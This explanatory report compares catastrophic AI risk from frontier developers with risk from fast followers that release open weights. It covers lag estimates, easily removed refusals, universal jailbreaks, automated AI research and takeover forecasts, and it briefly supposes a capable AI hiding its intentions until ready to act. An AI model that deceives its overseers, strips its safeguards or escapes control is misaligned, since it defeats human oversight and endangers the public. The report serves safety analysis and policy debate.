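# Whether catastrophic AI risk concentrates at the frontier or among fast followers

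## What the disagreement is about

People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about which developers add most to the danger. Some point to the few companies that build the most capable models, and others to the companies that build similarly capable models some months later and release them with weak safeguards or none.

The catastrophes in question include an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can stop. The extreme case is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. One response would be a taboo against building AI that people cannot control. A taboo is a prohibition that actors keep because they find breaking it shameful or unthinkable, whatever the punishment. Which actors it should bind depends on where the risk comes from.

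### Developers, models and safeguards

A frontier developer is a company whose best models, released or not, are among the most capable in existence. Unreleased models count because a company can use a model in its own research before it sells access to anyone. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a given level of capability some months after the frontier did. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. The lag can vary by skill, so a company may be close behind the frontier in hacking and further behind in biology.

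A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the usual definitions, under which outsiders can reach a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls, whereas anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Open-weight is not quite the same as open source, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven grades of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may use for any purpose. Publishing the weights is the step that matters here, because a developer can do it at any time but can never undo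 it.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. A developer can filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor its use, ban accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The first three require control over access, so the developer permanently loses them when it releases the weights. Trained refusals remain in the released model, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo them easily.

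### The two views

Much of the disagreement over whether frontier developers or fast followers pose the greater catastrophic risk depends on which danger people fear more, loss of control or misuse. Loss of control is a catastrophe in which an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop it. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written by the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, lists the two as separate risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists them as separate research problems, with one heading for the misuse of open-weight models and another for loss of control when AI automates frontier development.

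*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for the frontier view. It holds that the biggest danger is AI systems building better AI systems until one is too capable to contain. It argues that current open-weight models are not good enough to start that process and that developers behind the frontier lack the computing power for it. It concludes that frontier development has to stop, which does not require banning open weights. The post discloses that danielms works at a company that serves open-weight models. Kelsey Piper, who has no such tie, worries about the same frontier companies in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026). Piper cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated intention to give most of the work of AI development to AI, which leaves people with less and less oversight of it.

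Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, summarized the follower view in August 2026 when he said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". The remark appears in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, along with SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it faced. On this view, a model's danger depends on both what it can do and who can make it do it. A slightly weaker model that refuses nothing and that its maker cannot recall may therefore be more dangerous than the strongest model behind working filters. The Next Web also reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, in closed models from xAI and Google. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a flaw for every user at once.

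Both make narrower claims than the slogans on either side. The danielms post concerns the *immediate* problem and *current* open-weight models, and leaves open whether later models will be more dangerous. Papadatos warns against publishing dangerous capabilities but does not claim that frontier developers are safe. A person could agree with both and still have to decide which concern to act on first.

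### How a developer adds to the risk

A developer can add to catastrophic risk by being the first to create a dangerous capability, by spreading one that already exists, or by pressing other developers to hurry.

In hacking, an advanced capability recently appeared in one developer's model and then spread to another's. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself. It reports that within five months, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind and no meaningful safeguards. Anthropic published the analysis, so this is the leader's account of a follower, although it also describes the leader as having developed the capability first.

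A company can spread a capability without meaning to. Anyone who stole a frontier developer's model weights could remove the safeguards from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

Leaders and followers put pressure on each other. A follower close behind gives the leader a reason to cut testing short, and each new frontier model gives followers a target to match and may make their investors impatient. If this competition leads developers to drop one precaution after another, the result is usually called a race to the bottom. Amodei thinks such a race can worsen the risks of both loss of control and misuse.

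Usually, a frontier developer creates a capability first, and followers then copy and spread it. Some of the harm from a copied capability is therefore attributable to the frontier developer. How much depends on whether, and when, the follower would have developed the capability independently.

### Harm from the first system and harm from every holder

A single system can cause some kinds of harm. If an AI becomes capable enough to escape human control and does so, the outcome depends mainly on how careful the first developer was, and little on how many other developers were six months away from building an equally capable system.

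Other harms become more likely as more people gain the capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen poses little danger with most people but a large one with a few, and each additional copy makes it more likely to reach those few. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) uses the example of nuclear weapons to argue that states have learned to restrain themselves, but that among millions or billions of individuals an unlikely event becomes inevitable. It adds that the risk grows over time, because an old model's safeguards get easier to break while a pathogen it could help make stays just as deadly.

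Loss of control is mostly a harm that the first system can cause, and misuse is mostly one that grows with the number of holders, though there are exceptions. The staff of a leading company, or a government that seized its models, could misuse the first system. The risk of losing control could also grow with the number of holders if many groups were able to push downloaded models past the frontier by themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* recalls that critics feared this in 2016, when OpenAI planned to be open, because they did not yet know how much computing power progress would take. The essay argues that people who download a model today can use it but cannot improve on it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack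 of substantial evidence, and promise to add it if evidence appears. Z.ai co-wrote that framework, so a follower is judging the kind of release it makes itself.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the two kinds of harm compare. Suppose one leader has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, while 1,000 independent groups with a weaker capability each have a 0.01% chance. The chance that none of the groups causes a disaster is 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5%. That leaves about a 9.5% chance that at least one does, nearly twice the leader's figure, even though each group's risk is 1/500 of the leader's.

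Modest changes to the inputs reverse the answer:

| Leader's chance | Number of groups | Chance per group | Chance of at least one disaster among the groups | Larger source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | Groups |
| 5% | 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% | Leader |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.001% | 1.0% | Leader |
| 15% | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | Leader |
| 5% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | Groups |

If the leader has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and each group has a 0.01% chance, the risks from the two sides are equal at about 513 groups. Nobody knows the real inputs precisely enough for this calculation. It also treats every disaster as equally bad. Someone who thinks that losing control of a superintelligence would end humanity, while a terrorist attack would kill a great many people but not everyone, will give the leader's 5% far more weight.

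The result also depends on assuming independence, meaning that one group's success or failure is unrelated to another's. But groups that download the same model share its strengths and gaps. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the model meaningfully helps in an attack, and that if it does, each group's chance of success is 0.1%. Each group still has a 0.01% chance on average, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 9.5% to 6.3%. If there is instead a 1% chance that the model helps, and each group's chance is then 1%, the chance of at least one disaster falls to about 1%, well below the leader's. The average number of disasters is the same in all these cases, so a lower chance of any disaster means more disasters when there are any. Tse and colleagues describe a similar pattern for accidents, in which a flaw shared by many applications built on a few open models produces correlated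 failures that can cascade.

The response to one group's attack may also affect whether other groups can attack. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that governments will panic and ban open weights after the first small attacks. If so, most of the 1,000 groups would never get the chance to attack. The best reply, which the essay concedes, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack may come in time to serve as a warning. The essay also says AI takeover is different, because a capable AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

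### Absolute and marginal risk

The toy calculation measures absolute risk, the total chance of disaster from a given source. Arguments about releasing a particular model more often concern marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. Marginal risk can be negative. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders fend off attacks, and the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Papadatos calls the argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

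Marginal risk depends heavily on the comparison. An open model may add a lot of risk compared with an equally capable closed frontier model that has working safeguards, but almost none compared with last month's open model. A series of followers can each add little risk over the previous release while the total climbs. Ten releases that each add half a percentage point together add five points, as much as the leader in the example. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that small marginal increases can build up over time into a substantial overall risk.

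Leaders can use the same reasoning. A frontier developer that expects a rival to build the same system two months later can argue that its marginal contribution is two months of risk, and the rival can argue the same. Both may be right, but the system still gets built. A taboo therefore has to be based partly on absolute risk, since nearly every step can look small compared with what others have done or are about to do.

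### Whom a taboo could bind

A prohibition could bind only the leaders, as danielms asks. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard put a narrower version to Anthropic, saying that a company that wants AI to slow down and has the best model should make sure its own organisation cannot use that model for frontier research. Howard does not favour a slowdown and was holding the company to its own position. Anthropic has since accepted a small restriction. In November 2026, Amodei undertook that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future AI more capable (quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

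A prohibition could instead restrict the followers. Papadatos's rule, that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", covers anyone who publishes weights, but it mainly restricts followers as long as frontier developers keep their best models closed. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a loose precedent, since it let the states that already had the bomb keep it.

The prohibition could instead apply to everyone at a stated limit. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, whom Reece also quotes, propose evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would stop the leader first, then each follower that reached it. The rules need not be identical for everyone. Tse and colleagues adopt the same red lines for open-weight and closed models, but want lower warning thresholds for open models because a developer cannot intervene once it has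 published the weights.

Each narrower scope has a gap. If only the leaders stop, the followers catch up within months and become the frontier, unless they cannot make progress without the leaders. If only the followers stop, the leaders remain free to build the AI that people most fear losing control of. Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* raises a related difficulty for voluntary schemes, which need participation broad enough to prevent free-riding. The release of the Chinese open model Kimi K3 in July 2026 put that in question.

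Nationality is a poor guide to who falls on which side. Most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese as of September 2026, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, who wants the United States to build safer ones. But American companies also publish weights. OpenAI did so in August 2025 and later joined Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and over a hundred other companies in an open letter supporting the practice. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on one general index of capability, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A follower can also keep its model closed, and only self-interest stops a frontier developer from publishing its best model. A taboo on Chinese developers would therefore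 not cover Amazon, nor would a taboo on open weights cover what closed developers do internally.

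## How far followers trail the leaders

Followers can spread a dangerous capability only once they have it, so both views depend on how long followers take to catch up. Several groups have estimated this lag for open-weight models, and most estimates fall between two and ten months.

### Why leaders get there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) traces the pattern to the falling cost of training, using a simple model adapted from earlier work on training data. Chips get cheaper, and between 2006 and 2021 the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Training methods also improve, and between 2012 and 2022 the computation needed to recognise images at a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. As a result, the cost of training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over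 $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

A developer that spends i dollars on training compute gets a model with performance p = f(i). The function f rises over time, so a given budget buys higher performance each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Developers also need less money to reach a given performance, which they call the access effect. The access effect lets more developers reach last year's frontier, while the performance effect lets the biggest spender move beyond it.

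Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes some threshold. The biggest spender passes it first. After further improvements, a mid-sized company can afford to pass it too, and eventually so can a small group or an individual. By then the biggest spender is far past the threshold and may have encountered other dangerous capabilities that nobody else has reached yet.

This basic version assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer benefits from every improvement, and that developers can use only the models they train. In practice, leaders have raised their budgets faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, whereas GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Published or stolen model weights narrow the gap, because followers can use the model without paying to train it.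 Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also narrows it by letting a follower copy some of a leader's work.

The pattern can also fail in ways that matter for catastrophic risk. Some specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a large role in developing biological weapons. The leader's advantage also shrinks if better performance stops being useful above some level. A model that already gives complete and correct instructions for making a pathogen has little room to improve, so a follower that reaches that level has caught up for this purpose, however far the frontier has moved since.

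### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. On this scale, it found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models by an average of three months. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months.

The gap was about 7 points on the index in October and 8 in May, but the two figures are hard to compare because the scores changed in between. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were almost six points apart in the October data and less than three in the May data. The lags in months are easier to compare, though a difference of one month is weak evidence that the gap is growing. Individual scores are also quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 in April 2026, with a confidence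 interval from 148 to 159. That interval contains the scores of both GPT-5, from the previous August, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but some does not.

The May data also give a rough idea of the access effect's strength. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, about six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Better methods probably explain part of the difference, and distillation may explain another part.

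Raschka used a different general index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched its score and the release of its weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The 93-day figure for 3 December is higher because the lag grew by a day each day that no better open-weight model appeared. The lag is therefore shortest on release day and grows until the next such release. Other releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

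### Hacking

In July 2026, AISI published results for two open-weight models on hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

It gave them 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 typically required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

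AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack by themselves. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

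AISI combined the two kinds of test and estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. It had previously estimated 6 to 10 months from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

The longer lag on the simulated attacks may mean that followers' models are worse at sustained work than at separate skills. But AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. The networks had no active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the results probably understate their ability slightly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and judged that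 it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed, and AISI warned that its figures did not predict how soon followers would match them. By October, followers had covered most of that distance. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the gap with a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview had scored 165, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. It is unclear whether the lag really grew between July and October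 or whether AISI's and Epoch's tests differ.

### Why the estimates differ

The longest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong post whose authors run one of the benchmarks it covers. They used 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. For each benchmark, they set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first passing each score and an open-weight model first passing it. For example, DeepSeek-R1 passed several scores in January 2025, 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The gap was smallest around that time and has grown since. The latest figures were 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

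| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | About 7 months |
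| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The post explains its two figures by noting that developers can tune their models to public tests, either deliberately, to get a better score, or by failing to remove the questions from their training data. If followers do this more than leaders, public tests make them look closer than they are. The post adds that the lag in real work may be longer still, because even private tests resemble the tasks that developers train for. It presents this as speculation, but there is a little evidence for it. According to Mantell and Stewart, when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, and open-weight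 models struggled even with those.

The estimate of 8 to 10 months may also be too long. Some people who run private benchmarks test open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' versions sometimes work slightly worse. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which could have raised its models' scores. The analysis also rests on only about 110 comparisons, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the judgements about which to count. Private benchmarks probably give a better idea of how models handle unfamiliar work, but their figure could be a month or two too high.

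Public impressions can misjudge the gap by more than any benchmark does. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had been praised for matching models like Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable than Opus 4.8 at hacking, and AISI found its hacking ability closer to that of the two previous Opus versions in its comparison.

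These estimates cannot include models that nobody outside their developers has seen. As Raschka notes, frontier developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, followers trail by two months more than public releases indicate. Followers also hold models back, as Moonshot did when it announced Kimi K3 before publishing the weights.

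Which lag matters depends on the danger. For loss of control during a company's own research, it is the lag between developers' best internal models, which no public estimate measures. For misuse, it is the time until people can get a capable model and run it. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which an attacker would have to buy or rent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Someone who wants to run a model entirely at home may therefore have to wait longer than most of these estimates suggest.

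### What a lag in months means for ability

How much a six-month gap matters depends on how fast models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

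If the doubling time is D months, a model that trails by L months can handle tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lag gives a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the leader's model can handle tasks that take a person 24 hours, the follower's can handle tasks of about seven and a half hours. The factor is 1.8 for a three-month lag and 5.7 for a nine-month lag, so estimates of the lag that differ by a few months imply substantially different gaps in capability.

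This calculation takes the lags from general indexes and hacking tests but the doubling time from METR's own tasks, and followers could be closer or further behind on those. There is little direct evidence of the lag on METR's tasks. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that the last Chinese model METR had tested by then was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025. According to the commenter, it did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

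The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the factor for a six-month lag between about 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons were much less certain, but the factor does not depend on them. A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam also found that the task length inside OpenAI had grown much more slowly than extrapolated. If that is typical,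 six months makes less difference in real work than the factor of 3.2 implies.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the leader speeds up, so that the length of tasks it can complete doubles every 2.4 months instead of every 3.6, and the follower speeds up just enough to stay six months behind. After six months at the new pace, the leader can complete tasks 5.7 times as long as the follower can, up from 3.2 times.

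Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures of frontier capability, which seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of models trained to reason at length before they answer. Epoch cautions that the speedup may be weaker outside programming and mathematics. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's general index, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. AI that helps build better AI could speed up progress further, a possibility that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined.

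### Time to prepare

For misuse, the lag is useful mainly because it gives defenders time. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. For example, they can use a leading model to find and fix security flaws before attackers can exploit them with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period before a dangerous capability spreads, and they want governments to require large developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find.

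The time defenders can use may be much shorter than the lag. A developer may not notice straight away what its model can do, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a wide release. Defenders then need access to the model and staff with time to use it. If a developer takes one month to recognise a capability and another two to give defenders access, a six-month lag leaves defenders three months. A hospital or water company without access gets no direct help from the leader's model during the lag, though it may benefit from repairs its software suppliers make.

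Repairs also have to reach users, and Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could work backwards from a published repair to an attack before users received the update. Governments can also waste the time. In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, while Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

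A lead may help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Any treatment it did find would still need testing and manufacture, which could take longer than the few months before followers catch up.

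## AI that speeds up AI research: METR's study of Anthropic in 2026

The main argument for the frontier view is that if a leading company can use its best AI model to build a better one, it may pull away from its followers. The most dangerous systems may then exist inside that company before anyone outside knows about them. In November 2026, METR published a study of how far Anthropic has gone in using AI to do AI research.

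### How automated research would concentrate danger

The usual name for the process is recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term to any case where AI helps improve AI, even when people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

AI begins to speed up AI research when a company trains a model that can do part of a researcher's job, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and interpreting the results. The company puts many copies of the model to work on its own research, possibly well before customers can use it. The copies help find better training methods, so the next model arrives sooner or is more capable than it would have been. That model then takes over more of the research. This all happens inside one company, and outsiders learn of it only when the company releases a model or chooses to describe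 what it has.

Models have become much better at some of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing research is easier than doing original research, but it is probably a prerequisite.

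People would also check less and less of this work. Piper expects them eventually to do little more than read the results of experiments that AIs have run. A model with aims its developers did not intend would then help shape its successor without close human review. Forethought also expects faster AI progress to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. Legislation, for example, does not speed up just because companies train models faster.

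### What METR found

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly for analysing the data.

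METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was quite uncertain, and said it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

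Much of the acceleration is visible only in Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails when the graph includes the unreleased models. If this is typical, governments and researchers who rely on public models will notice an acceleration late.

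METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report, agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Since METR judged their risk to be low, the frontier view depends on what later models will be able to do.

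The public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave somewhat different impressions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates, but 2 matters because of Anthropic's safety policy, which counts progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause.

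### Limits of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

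Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. If so, secrecy keeps followers further behind but also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how fast the leader is moving. A government that wanted to enforce a limit on automated research would need some of the evidence Anthropic removed.

As Lorica notes, much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. A model can learn such tasks by trying repeatedly and seeing whether it succeeded. Choosing which research question is worth a month of work gives much slower and vaguer feedback, and models may be improving at it less quickly.

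A weakness at such work would matter, because a company can automate many tasks without gaining much speed if the remaining ones are still slow. If AI did four fifths of a project ten times as fast and people did the rest at the old speed, the project would take 28% as long as before (0.8/10 + 0.2), a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Most of that time would be spent on the fifth that people did.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

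Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled Anthropic's overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation starts from effective compute, a common measure of what goes into a model:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the training methods

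The growth rates of compute and efficiency add together. If they used to contribute equally and only efficiency speeds up, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If efficiency used to contribute twice as much as compute, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributed to it.

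Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas for better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra computing power, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by ten, which is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

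AI can speed up AI research without causing runaway progress. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large. As a multiple of the original improvement, the total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and grows without limit if r is 1 or more. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified model, that puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop adds 11% to 25% to the original improvement.

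Naam published that estimate in September 2026, before METR's study, and warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. A doubling due mostly to AI would suggest a stronger loop, though the two estimates measure different things. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a sceptic would most want to read.

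Several forecasters changed their minds after the study. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people have overreacted. These forecasts largely extrapolate from the same few numbers, so they add little independent evidence.

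### Whether followers could start the same process

Current open-weight models are too weak to start this process, according to danielms, but that may not be true for long because followers' models are also improving. The claim that followers lack the computing power could remain true even after an open model became good enough.

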